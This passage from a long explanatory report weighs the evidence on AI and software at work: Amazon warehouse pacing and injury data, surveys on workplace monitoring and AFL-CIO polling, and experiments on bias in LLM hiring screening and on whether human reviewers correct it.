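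The two findings are compatible because a fit, experienced picker may work quickly and safely while a colleague is injured struggling to reach the same target. Core AI could not test for this because it had workers' actual rates but not their targets. It also could not follow individuals over time, so some of the slow workers it counted may have been slow because they were already hurt. Its report acknowledged both problems. The report is a fair criticism of the claim that fast workers get hurt more, but it is weak evidence that the targets are safe.

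Amazon says that it never used Project Soteria and that the analysis was unsound. It also cites a court case in which Washington's labor department accused it of exposing workers to ergonomic hazards. After six weeks of testimony, a judge threw out the citations in 2024 because the department had not shown that the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the decision survived an appeal. The ruling means that the state failed to prove its case about the warehouses it had cited. It is stronger evidence than the company's other main argument, that injuries fell while deliveries got faster. Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to shorter distances and fewer handling steps, so delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast any one person has to work.

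A smaller trial is easier to interpret. Between April and June 2021, a warehouse in Washington moved pickers to another job for at least a quarter of each shift. Their musculoskeletal injuries fell by half. Their average picking rate dropped at first from 300 items an hour to 260, but was above 300 by the end of the trial. Three months at one site is limited evidence, but it supports the idea that repetition causes strains and suggests that an employer can reduce them without abandoning scanners or targets.

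### Separating the robots from the pace

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023), the best independent study of injury records, found 40 percent fewer severe injuries and 77 percent more non-severe ones at warehouses with robots. It used data from more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Severe injuries are those that made the worker miss work, and non-severe injuries are the strains that usually lead to light duty.

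The effect on total injuries depends on the mix of severe and non-severe ones. Suppose a traditional warehouse has three severe and three non-severe injuries per 100 workers. By the study's percentages, a robotic warehouse would have 1.8 severe and 5.3 non-severe injuries per 100 workers, so the total would rise from 6 to 7.1.

The researchers attribute at least part of the increase to the faster pace of work. They also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that in these posts, people at robotic sites called the job "not physically exhausting" but in some cases had to pick two to three times as many items as people elsewhere. The increase in non-severe injuries was especially marked around Prime Day and the winter holidays, which fits the researchers' explanation. A robotic site that offered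 light duty more readily would also show fewer severe and more non-severe injuries, but there is no obvious reason for such a policy to have more effect at those times.

Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable injuries and lost-time injuries than its other sites. The comparison covers a later year than the study, after Amazon had changed some equipment, and doesn't adjust for differences between the buildings, so it could be accurate without contradicting the study.

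Even this study doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring, because Amazon's traditional warehouses also use scanners and targets. Research on algorithmic management relies mostly on workers' reports of their own health. *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents* (Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues, 2025) found those links among logistics workers at a single point in time. A larger European analysis, *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems*, covered 27,242 workers in many occupations and adjusted for other sources of stress at work. Each additional function that software performed, such as monitoring or assigning tasks, was associated with only 6 to 11 percent higher odds of a reported health problem.

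Injury rates also change for reasons unrelated to software. Davies, Park and Stansbury studied minimum wage increases in California from 2000 to 2019 and found that a 10 percent increase led to about 4 percent more injuries among low-wage workers, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Higher minimum wages bring an unexpected cost* (2026). If employers responded by demanding more work per hour, supervisors could have enforced the faster pace without software. Researchers comparing monitored and unmonitored workplaces would have to account for differences in pay, staffing and demand before attributing injuries to the monitoring.

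### Software that protects workers

The 40 percent reduction in severe injuries is the best evidence that automation can make warehouses safer, though it concerns robots in general, not AI in particular. Amazon also uses algorithms to direct workers to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, so that they bend and stretch less. The company says this reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5 percent and on the shoulder by 7 percent. These figures measure strain, and Amazon has not said how many injuries the change prevented. Amazon also lists among its safety measures the delivery van cameras that detect unsafe driving and give the driver tips at the next stop, but it doesn't give crash rates from before and after their introduction.

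The system that sets the pace could also limit it. Project Soteria proposed that robotic sites wait 10 to 15 seconds before sending the next shelf to a station, which would give workers a short rest many times a day. Another internal project, Elderwand, calculated how many picks a worker could make before the risk of back injury became too high. Amazon adopted neither. It stopped the first on Core AI's advice and says a trial of forced breaks under the second was ineffective. Both limits would have needed the same scanner data now used to identify slow workers, which is an argument for regulating targets as well as monitoring.

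### How much of the injury toll is due to software

Nobody has produced a credible national estimate of injuries caused by software-paced work, and the records are only enough to set some limits. If software had caused all 39,062 of Amazon's recordable cases in 2024, they would have been about 1.6 percent of the official national count, or half a percent of Shuler's 7.5 million. Other employers use similar systems, so the national share could be larger, but their injury reports don't record which sites use them.

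Software pacing could account for a much larger share of cases within Amazon's warehouses. Their 2024 rate was 6.2, compared with 3.7 at other warehouses, so they would have had about 40 percent fewer cases at the other warehouses' rate. Pace that software measures and enforces probably explains some of that excess, given the results on warnings, repetition and robots. Robots that take variety out of the job, understaffing in peak weeks and more complete recording of light-duty cases could explain the rest. The share due to pacing could also be higher than 40 percent, because many of the other warehouses time their workers too.

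A better estimate would require following the same workers over time, recording their targets, actual rates, warnings and injuries, and then changing the target at some sites while keeping the robots, staffing and time off the same. Amazon has the scanners and the workforce to do this. It came closest with the pilot that would have slowed the robots, which it canceled.

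## Surveys: how many workers are monitored and what they want

National estimates of monitoring come from surveys because employers' injury reports don't show which workplaces use software to monitor staff. Shuler took her figures from a poll that David Binder Research conducted with the AFL-CIO. The firm surveyed 1,588 people from April 14 to 22, 2026, and the AFL-CIO published the results on May 12, two weeks after the speech.

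### Who answered the AFL-CIO poll

The AFL-CIO's *New Polling*, the press release on the results, gives percentages but no sample size, margin of error or full question wording, and refers readers to a memo for the methodology. People's World reports a weighted sample of 1,164 registered voters, including an oversample of 364 union members, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Pollsters oversample a small group by interviewing more of its members than a random draw would supply, so that they can report the group's answers separately. They then give each of those people less weight in the overall results. Without that weighting, union members would have made up at least 31 percent of the sample, about three times their share of American workers.

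The 2.9-point margin of error fits the smaller sample better. For a percentage near 50, the margin for a simple random sample is about 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents, which gives 2.9 points for 1,164 people and 2.5 points for 1,588. But weighting usually widens the margin, so a weighted sample of 1,588 could also have a margin of 2.9 points.

Shuler spoke of more than 1,200 workers, which matches neither total. She may have meant the 1,224 left after subtracting the 364 extra union members from 1,588, but that doesn't explain the figure in People's World. The National Press Club's report mentions a "four-month-long survey." The interviews took nine days, but the press release describes a larger project that also included focus groups and surveys by Data for Progress, a progressive polling organization. Four months is plausible for all of that. The main percentages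 in the speech match those in the release, so she was evidently citing the same poll.

Whether the respondents were workers matters more. The release attributes the results to "working people", while People's World describes a sample of registered voters, some of whom must be retired or out of work. The release limits its figures on employers' disclosure to "those currently working". A sample of registered voters also leaves out noncitizens and people who never registered, some of whom do the kind of warehouse, kitchen and delivery work that Shuler talked about.

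### What 95 percent agreed to

The most popular proposal in the poll, with 95 percent support, was to "require a human to be the final decision-maker" on issues affecting individual workers and their employment, according to People's World. Broadband Breakfast reported it in similar terms, but the National Press Club reported that 95 percent said AI should not be used for hiring, firing or setting pay. That would be a ban, which is stricter than the human review respondents had endorsed.

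Suppose a company receives 500 applications for a job. Software ranks them, and a manager interviews the top ten and hires one. A ban on AI in hiring would forbid this, but a rule requiring a human to make the final decision would probably allow it, at least for the ten people the manager met. The proposal, as People's World quotes it, doesn't make clear whether a human made the final decision about the other 490. The 95 percent figure also doesn't measure whether a person at the end of the process catches the software's mistakes, which researchers have tested in experiments.

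Such near-unanimous support also depends on how a pollster asks. Most people will agree that workers should be informed or protected if the question mentions no drawbacks. Even a small change in method produces lower numbers. In what appears to be the Data for Progress poll, 79 percent said AI shouldn't be used without meaningful human oversight and 85 percent said workers must know if AI is monitoring them, according to *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* in The School Leader, a school administrators' union publication. The comparable figures in the Binder poll were 95 and 94 percent.

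The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024) reports a harder test, a 2024 survey of 1,273 workers by the polling company YouGov. Respondents read about a bill that would make employers disclose electronic monitoring and let workers correct the data behind decisions such as discipline. They also read supporters' argument that it would protect privacy and prevent the use of faulty information, and opponents' argument that it would be costly and limit employers' ability to manage.

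In that survey 53 percent supported the bill, 15 percent opposed it, and the remaining third were unsure or took neither side. Of those who took a side, 78 percent were in favor. The parties were also further apart than in the AFL-CIO's research. The federation reports gaps of only 3 to 6 points between Democrats and Republicans on transparency, human oversight and worker voice, whereas 62 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans supported the bill in the YouGov survey. The two polls covered different measures almost two years apart, so the wording can't explain the whole difference. But the YouGov result is a better guide to a political campaign, where voters would hear from employers too.

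Non-union polling has also found support for limits on monitoring. Pew Research Center's earlier survey, *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*, found that most Americans opposed employers using AI to track workers' movements while they work.

The other proposals in the Binder poll were less popular. Support was 92 percent for guardrails against misuse of AI at work and 85 percent for giving workers a say in how technology for their jobs is designed. About 75 percent supported strengthening union contracts in general, the lowest figure People's World reports for a worker protection. Of the proposals, this one would most directly strengthen the AFL-CIO's affiliates.

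### The "10-to-1 gap"

Among respondents with jobs, 7 percent said their employer had disclosed how or when AI was monitoring their work, and 70 percent said it had not. The AFL-CIO calls this a "10-to-1 gap" between what workers expect and what employers tell them, but the ratio compares workers who reported no disclosure with those who reported some. Comparing the 94 percent who said workers should know about AI monitoring with the 7 percent who reported disclosure gives a ratio of more than 13 to 1.

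The 70 percent probably includes people whom no AI monitors. A roofer whose boss keeps the schedule on a whiteboard could truthfully say that the boss had disclosed no AI monitoring, and so could a call center agent whose employer secretly uses AI to score every call. To tell them apart, the pollster would first have to ask whether AI monitors the person's work, and the release doesn't mention such a question.

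Of every 100 employed respondents, seven said their employer had told them about AI monitoring, 70 said it had not, and 23 gave neither answer. The table shows how the 7-to-70 ratio changes if some of the 70 were not monitored by AI.

| Of the 70, not monitored by AI | Monitored but not told | Told | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 7 | 10 to 1 |
| 40 | 30 | 7 | about 4 to 1 |
| 50 | 20 | 7 | about 3 to 1 |
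| 63 | 7 | 7 | 1 to 1 |

The two middle rows are the most realistic. In a much larger survey from 2025, 40 percent of employees said no technology monitored their work performance. By Shuler's account, about half of the AFL-CIO's respondents said their employers already use AI. If the other half's employers really don't use it, 50 of the 100 have nothing to disclose.

The ratio could also be higher than 10 to 1, because workers who are unsure whether their employer has disclosed anything have not received clear notice. If AI monitored all 100 workers and the 23 unsure ones were counted as not told, the ratio would be 93 to 7. Surveying workers can't settle the ratio, because those monitored in secret don't know it. That would take employers' records of which systems they run, which workers they monitor and what notice they gave.

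The poll supports Shuler's complaint that few workers have heard from their employers about AI monitoring, but it doesn't show that ten employers conceal monitoring for every one that discloses it.

### Counting monitored workers

Three other surveys measured monitoring itself, with results that range from 37 to 90 percent.

| Survey | Respondents | What counted as monitoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
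| YouGov, July 2024 | 1,273 US workers | Cameras, location tracking, device monitoring or productivity tracking | 69% |
| YouGov, July 2024 | The same workers | Productivity tracking only | 37% |
| American Job Quality Study, early 2025 | Employees among 18,429 working adults | Technology that monitors work performance | 42% |
| OECD survey | Managers at US employers | Software that partly or fully monitors workers | 90% |

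Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist at Columbia University, designed the YouGov survey. He had worked in the Biden administration's Labor Department, and he co-directs a research center that works with labor organizations. In his 2024 report, 68 percent of workers had at least one form of monitoring. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2026) puts the figure at 69 percent, a difference within the survey's 3.3-point margin of error.

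The 69 percent figure combines answers to four questions. Of all workers, 52 percent reported monitoring of their computers, phones or tablets, 45 percent cameras, 37 percent productivity tracking and 27 percent location tracking. Many reported more than one kind. The camera question asked about video monitoring of "your work or workplace", so a camera above a shop's front door would count even if it was there to catch thieves. The location question mentioned key cards. These practices do collect data, but that is very different from an app dismissing people.

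Jobs for the Future, a nonprofit that works on employment and training, led the American Job Quality Study with the Families & Workers Fund, the Upjohn Institute and the polling company Gallup. The sample ranged from conventional employees to gig and informal workers, but only people who worked for an employer or client were asked about monitoring (Jobs for the Future, 2025). The question covered only the use of technology to monitor work performance. It is similar to YouGov's productivity question, and the two results, 42 and 37 percent, are also close.

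The 42 percent also includes employees who reported only a little monitoring. Twelve percent said technology monitored their performance "a lot", 14 percent said "some" and 16 percent said "a little", so counting only the first two groups would give 26 percent. Another 17 percent didn't know, and Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied* suggests this means some employers could be clearer. Hertel-Fernandez also helped with that article, so the two surveys share a researcher, but they used different samples and polling firms.

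The third survey, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covered managers in the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's 2026 report, 90 percent of the American managers used software to monitor workers, and 90 percent used algorithmic management. Managers in the other five countries reported much less of both.

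The 90 percent figure can't be read as a share of workers, because a manager says yes if the software covers anyone on the staff. If nine out of ten equal-sized companies each monitored a third of their employees, 90 percent of the managers would report monitoring, but only 30 percent of the workers would be monitored. The OECD's definition was also broad, covering software that tracks hours worked, completed tasks, the content of calls and emails, and health and safety. Managers also know about systems that their staff have never noticed, so the workers' answers probably miss some monitoring.

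None of the three surveys measures how many American workers AI monitors, which limits their use for Shuler's purposes. YouGov and Gallup asked about electronic or technological monitoring, whether or not it involves AI, and the OECD asked about software in general. The best summary is that about two in five employees know of technology that tracks their performance, and about two in three know of some electronic monitoring.

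### Who reports being monitored

In the YouGov survey, workers reported monitoring at similar rates whatever their education or weekly pay, but the rates differed widely by employer size. Some form of monitoring was reported by 88 percent of people at organizations with at least 1,000 workers, compared with 43 percent at those with fewer than ten. The rate also differed by race, at 82 percent for Black workers, 73 percent for Hispanic workers and 65 percent for white workers. Hertel-Fernandez attributes the differences to the occupations and industries in which people work.

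Scheduling showed a wider gap. A computer system set schedules at least some of the time for 52 percent of Black workers, 46 percent of Hispanic workers and 30 percent of white workers. Across the workforce, 40 percent had their schedules or tasks assigned automatically. Black and Hispanic workers would therefore be affected most if such systems were unfair. But the figures don't show that any program treated two similar workers differently, so they are not evidence of discrimination in the sense Shuler meant.

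Among union members, 85 percent reported being monitored, compared with 64 percent of other workers. Their employers may monitor more, or their unions may have made them more aware of it. Some union contracts require employers to give notice of monitoring.

Other surveys measure how many workers use AI themselves, rather than how many are monitored. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports from the second year of the American Job Quality Study that 28 percent of US employees use AI at work at least weekly and 54 percent have not used it there. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) found almost the same weekly share, 29 percent. A warehouse picker whose scanner times every item could be among the 54 percent. The finding that most employees have not used AI at work therefore doesn't contradict Shuler's claim that employers use it on them.

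Not all workers resent being monitored. In the interviews that accompanied the 2025 job quality study, an insurance administrator described a supervisor who could see every email and offered help when a deadline was near. The administrator called it "a really good system of support". A telecoms technician at another company complained of a daily report on how hard drivers pressed the brake and gas pedals. Among employees whose performance was monitored "a lot" by technology, 61 percent wanted more influence over new technology than they had, compared with 45 percent of those with no monitoring. This suggests that much of the demand comes from something other than surveillance.

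### Monitoring, pace and injury

The YouGov survey also included questions about health and safety and, unlike the Amazon injury records, covered workers in every industry. The table compares workers who said their employer tracked their productivity electronically "all the time" with workers who said it never did.

| | Tracked all the time | Never tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Work faster than is healthy or safe | 46% | 15% |
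| Feel anxious at work | 53% | 41% |
| Injured at work in the past year | about 9% | about 4% |
| Injured and needed medical attention | 7% | 2% |

Automatic task assignment showed much the same pattern. Of the people whose tasks a computer always assigned, 47 percent said they worked too fast and 10 percent had been injured, compared with 15 and 5 percent of those whose tasks a computer never assigned.

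Some of the difference could arise because dangerous industries monitor workers more. Hertel-Fernandez therefore adjusted for industry and occupation, the size and type of organization, union presence, and workers' age, gender, race, education and time in the job. The adjusted injury rates were 9.6 percent for constantly tracked workers and 5.2 percent for untracked workers. He calls the result suggestive and says the survey can't be used to determine whether monitoring causes the harm.

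One reason is that everyone answered only once, so the injury may have come first, as with the warnings in Amazon's own study. Another is that categories such as "warehousing" cover very different jobs, and within a category, an employer that pushes people hard may also buy more tracking software. Workers also reported both the monitoring and the outcomes themselves. Those who feel rushed may notice monitoring that a more relaxed colleague ignores, which would create a link even where the employer treats them the same.

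The injury result is also based on few people. About 90 of the 1,273 respondents (7 percent) had been injured, and they were spread across every level of monitoring, so a handful of different answers could noticeably change the gap. The result on pace is more reliable because the difference is 31 points and many more people reported the problem.

How employers use the data seems to matter more than whether they collect it. Of the workers who strongly agreed that monitoring was used to discipline people, 57 percent said they worked too fast, compared with 14 percent of those who strongly disagreed. When the statement was that monitoring discouraged workers from raising problems, the figures were 67 and 14 percent. Hertel-Fernandez found no link between monitoring and pace or injury where workers said that it protected their safety or helped them improve.

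This fits Amazon's internal finding that pausing automatic warnings had helped reduce injuries. It also supports Shuler's position that AI at work should be limited rather than banned, since the same camera could be associated with either result. But the answers describe how workers see their employer's motives, and someone who already feels overworked may be quicker to conclude that a camera is there to punish. Researchers would have to vary how the data is used while keeping the pace of work constant to find out how much of the link this explains.

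### Trust in unions

Shuler says workers trust unions more than either party to protect them from AI. The AFL-CIO's release gives unions a net trust score of plus 26, which matches the figures reported in People's World that 38 percent of voters rated unions positively on AI and 12 percent negatively. Positive ratings were 17 percent for the Democratic Party, 10 percent for Republicans and 6 percent for employers.

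Unions came first by a wide margin, but half the voters were neither positive nor negative about them. The release says that workers "overwhelmingly" trust unions to deliver protections, which is true only compared with institutions that people trust even less.

An earlier AFL-CIO survey shows how much results depend on the question asked. In August 2025 David Binder Research asked 2,473 workers how much they trusted various groups overall, and counted both "quite a bit" and "some" as trust. On that measure, 51 percent of workers who trusted neither party still trusted unions, according to a presentation from ATU, the transit workers' union. A worker can have some general trust in unions without having an opinion of their work on AI.

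General approval of unions is higher still, at 71%. Maine AFL-CIO publicized that figure in September 2026 in *Poll Finds 71% of Americans Approve of Unions*. It presumably comes from an August telephone survey of about 1,200 adults by Gallup (2026), which has no stake in the answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, commissioned its own poll of 1,000 registered voters. In *2025 National Survey on Unions*, Spencer (2025) grants that unions may be liked in the abstract but reports strong skepticism about specific proposals that unions support.

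The Chamber asked about matters such as the speed of union elections, and the AFL-CIO asked about protections from AI. Each chose subjects on which it could expect agreement. Both results can be right, and together they suggest that Shuler can count on more public support for a rule about AI than for a law that makes it easier to form a union.

### Trust in AI and expectations of it

Polls by organizations other than unions also find Americans wary of AI, though often for reasons unrelated to their employers. A March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 21 percent of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, while 76 percent trusted it only some of the time or hardly ever. The pollsters found this striking because 51 percent said they used AI for research. The question is about accuracy, and a worker could consider a scheduling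 program accurate and still object to it.

The Ipsos poll, sponsored by the progressive economic policy group Groundwork Collaborative, is closer to Shuler's subject. Ipsos interviewed 1,533 members of the labor force from June 11 to 16, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. The group's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 51 percent expected the benefits of AI at work to go only or mostly to business owners and executives, while 6 percent expected most or all of them to go to workers. This almost exactly matches the division Shuler's "anti-greed" line describes.

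Two-thirds of the workers also expected AI to make work worse. The question had them choose between a future in which AI eliminates jobs and puts more pressure on workers and one in which it frees them from repetitive tasks and helps with harder ones. Workers who expected some of each still had to choose one, so the result measures the balance of their expectations better than it measures any particular fear.

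People were less pessimistic about their own jobs, and their answers varied by education, income and race. Among workers with a college degree, 46 percent believed AI would help them and improve their job, compared with 19 percent of those with a high school education. Ten percent of workers earning under $50,000 thought AI would replace their job altogether, twice the share among high earners. Twelve percent of Black workers expected this, compared with 4 percent of white workers.

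Even in the most worried of these groups, only about one worker in eight expected to lose a job to AI. Workers may overestimate or underestimate that risk, and those who expect to keep their jobs may still fear lower pay or a faster pace of work. But the poll suggests that Shuler's warning about displacement is closer to what many workers expect for the country than to what they expect for themselves.

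Repeated surveys are valuable because political opinion on AI can change quickly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March, before Shuler's speech, and 1,320 in June and July, after it. It published the full distribution of answers to each question by party, age and use of AI, and included people who were unsure in the totals. If the AFL-CIO repeated its poll in that form and first asked respondents whether AI monitors them, the results could show whether employers are telling more workers about monitoring than in April 2026.

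## Experiments: biased hiring software, human review and AI as an aid

Experiments can show whether a person with the final say catches the software's mistakes, because researchers control what the software recommends and who sees it. They can test three of Shuler's points: that employers must not use AI to discriminate, that people should make employment decisions, and that AI should augment workers. Hiring is the easiest employment decision to study because researchers can invent a job applicant more easily than an employee facing dismissal.

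### Paired résumés

A paired-résumé test uses two job applications that are identical except for one sign of group membership, usually the name. Researchers send both to the same employer and count the callbacks. A single pair proves little, because an employer may call only one of two matching applicants by chance. Over thousands of pairs, these chance differences cancel out, and any remaining gap comes from that one difference in the applications.

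Researchers first used the method on human recruiters. In a 2004 study in Boston and Chicago, applications with distinctively white names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. A 2022 study sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 1.6 points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites both results and tests 14 language models in the recruiter's place. Each model read a real job posting and an invented candidate's profile, then answered yes or no to offering a phone interview. It judged the candidate's twin separately, and repeated this for 24,024 pairs.

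OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, said yes to only the white-named twin in 953 pairs and to only the Black-named twin in 443. In all the other pairs it gave both the same answer. The gap in callback rates is therefore:

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

That is slightly larger than the gap at the companies in the 2022 study. But of the 13 newer models, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 newer models tested favored women, by as much as 5.8 points.

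The researchers suggest that developers' efforts to correct models' behavior after initial training reversed the bias. They didn't test this, and their evidence for the older pattern comes from a single model. Favoring Black or female applicants is still discrimination, so the results support Shuler's concern that hiring software can treat people unequally, but not the assumption that it always disadvantages the same groups as human recruiters have.

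### Why the tests disagree

Other audits have found much larger gaps, or none. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with simple tests in which models showed little bias when told not to discriminate. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The same models then favored Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percent, even though they were still told not to discriminate.

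By contrast, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026) found little or no bias by name in four models that screened 210 résumés for 14 jobs. The names included Indian surnames associated with particular castes. But when the models compared two résumés, the order of the résumés significantly changed which one they picked. An applicant who loses a job because of that order has been treated arbitrarily, but an audit that looks only for differences between groups may miss it.

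In 2024, researchers at the University of Washington reported a third pattern. Their three models favored white-associated names 85 percent of the time and female-associated names only 11 percent of the time. Those percentages count how often a group came out ahead, not by how much, so they aren't comparable with a gap in callbacks. The models converted each résumé and job description into numbers and ranked the résumés by how closely they matched the job, whereas Gao and colleagues asked for a judgment in words. An employer could call either kind of system AI screening.

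The direction of the bias can depend on what a model is asked. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as more qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less. A test that counted only callbacks would have missed the pay gap.

Telling the model to ignore the applicant's identity and deleting names both look unreliable as remedies. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested the instruction in a Japanese setting, and a preference for women persisted in all five models. Karvonen and Marks found that when names are deleted, bias can return through a college affiliation, for example with Morehouse, a historically Black college. They had more success adjusting the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to race and gender, which brought the gaps below 2.5 percent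 in every case. An employer that rents access to a vendor's model usually can't do that itself.

These differences between models and settings are a reason to test the exact system an employer uses, which is the idea behind bias-audit laws. They also make it hard to say how much discrimination hiring software causes in practice. Outside researchers mostly test models that anyone can buy, using their own instructions, while employers use commercial products whose settings and applicant records are private. Some of those records may emerge in court. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a maker of screening software, must face class-action claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants, according to Gao and colleagues. The name tests cover race and gender but provide little evidence about age or disability, which the AFL-CIO's principles also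 mention.

### Do people correct biased advice?

Shuler's answer to such software is to have a person make the final decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well people resist biased advice. The University of Washington team analyzed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people recruited online. They simulated the AI, which let them set its bias exactly.

Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, depending on the version. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who chose that person. Everyone else therefore had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other, which revealed a preference. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse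 practitioner or construction manager.

| Simulated AI advice | Advice favoring white candidates | Chance that people chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

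People showed almost no racial preference when they chose on their own, but they reproduced whatever preference the advice contained. They resisted a little only when the bias was total. Even those who called the advice poor changed their choices.

The design probably makes people look more obedient than they would be at work. Participants had to choose three of four equally good candidates, so the advice served as a tiebreaker and they lost nothing by following it. A recruiter might well refuse to pass over someone who was clearly better. The participants also weren't professional recruiters, although those with hiring experience weren't noticeably better at resisting the advice.

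Professionals followed the AI less in an experiment by the European Commission's research center, but they did not remove the bias either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany in 2023 for the study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Participants chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed on a real task. Some worked alone, some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from an AI that favored men and Germans.

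The researchers warned the last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate, but the warning didn't help much. Participants followed the biased AI as often as the fair one. Those working alone had somewhat favored women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the biased AI turned it into a preference for men.

Even when the AI's grades clearly favored one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55 percent of the time. Unlike the applicants in the Washington résumés, these applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, so participants had other grounds for choosing. Participants' own preferences for a gender or nationality influenced their choices with or without AI advice. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy research group, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

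### What a human final decision can achieve

A reviewer sees one applicant at a time, but discrimination by software is often visible only across many decisions. A bias as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's would give applicants with white-sounding names about two extra callbacks per hundred. Each decision could look reasonable, and a reviewer reading a single file couldn't tell whether the name had changed the result. Asking the software for its reasons may not help, because Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding explanations for biased decisions.

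Many employers would also already satisfy a rule that only required a person to approve hiring decisions. A 2024 survey cited by Wilson and colleagues found that only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review. At the others, the rule would change little unless it also said what the person must check.

The best case for human involvement comes from real recruiters in Denmark. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software offered recruiters a list of 100 people. Recruiters could use the list, search the database themselves, or do both. The researchers calculated the share of available women whom recruiters contacted and divided it by the share of available men they contacted. A result of 1 means equal rates, and 0.7 means recruiters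 contacted women at 70 percent of the men's rate.

| How candidates were chosen | Women's rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations first | 0.85 |
| Their choices from the software's list | 0.79 |
| Their choices from later searches | 0.88 |

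The candidates recruiters chose from the software's list were more balanced than the list itself, but slightly less balanced than those chosen by colleagues who had ignored it. The advantage of combining recruiters and software came from the searches the recruiters ran afterwards. A reviewer who can only approve or reject shortlisted names would lose that advantage, and so would the applicants the software left out.

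The comparison wasn't randomized. Recruiters chose when to use the list, and the lists they used were already a little more balanced than average, at 0.71, so some of the difference may come from the kind of vacancy. The ratio also doesn't adjust for the occupations being advertised, and Jobindex doesn't know who got the jobs. Still, the evidence comes from 27 months of recruiters' normal work, and it shows that review can reduce a bias without removing it.

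It also suggests that closer attention helped, because the balance improved at each stage as recruiters moved from seeing a candidate's summary to opening the CV and then to making contact. Recruiters' time and freedom to look beyond the list are therefore worth protecting. The professionals in the European experiment also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

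Better software doesn't guarantee better review. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier experiment in which experienced recruiters did better with lower-quality AI, apparently because good advice made them less attentive. Bias training is also unproven. In the Washington study, people who first took a test of their unconscious associations seemed to favor candidates who defied racial stereotypes about 13 percent more, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

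Individual reviewers can't see a pattern across thousands of applicants, so someone has to compare the results by group. Wilson and Caliskan call for impact assessments and for rules that cover unintentional harm in their 2025 policy article, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*. Both measures would apply even when the final decision-maker meant to be fair.

Human review may have value even where it doesn't change the outcome. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes two studies in which applicants rejected by AI thought better of the organization if a manager then reviewed the decision. This fits the polls, but it also means applicants' satisfaction is a poor test of whether the manager corrected any errors.

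None of these experiments involved a dismissal, and their findings don't easily apply to one. A recruiter compares strangers on paper, while a supervisor knows the worker and may have set the target the worker missed. In a dismissal, the software often supplies a record rather than a recommendation. The Amazon manager in DuPont who excused 14 of a worker's 48 idle minutes had to find out what the worker had been doing, and could ask. That could make human review more effective for dismissals than for résumés. But a manager who is also under pressure to meet targets may have less reason to look for mistakes.

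### When AI conducts the interview

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) provide evidence that AI can do part of a recruiter's job without harming applicants. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start that it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the humans. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardized test, then decided whether to make an offer.

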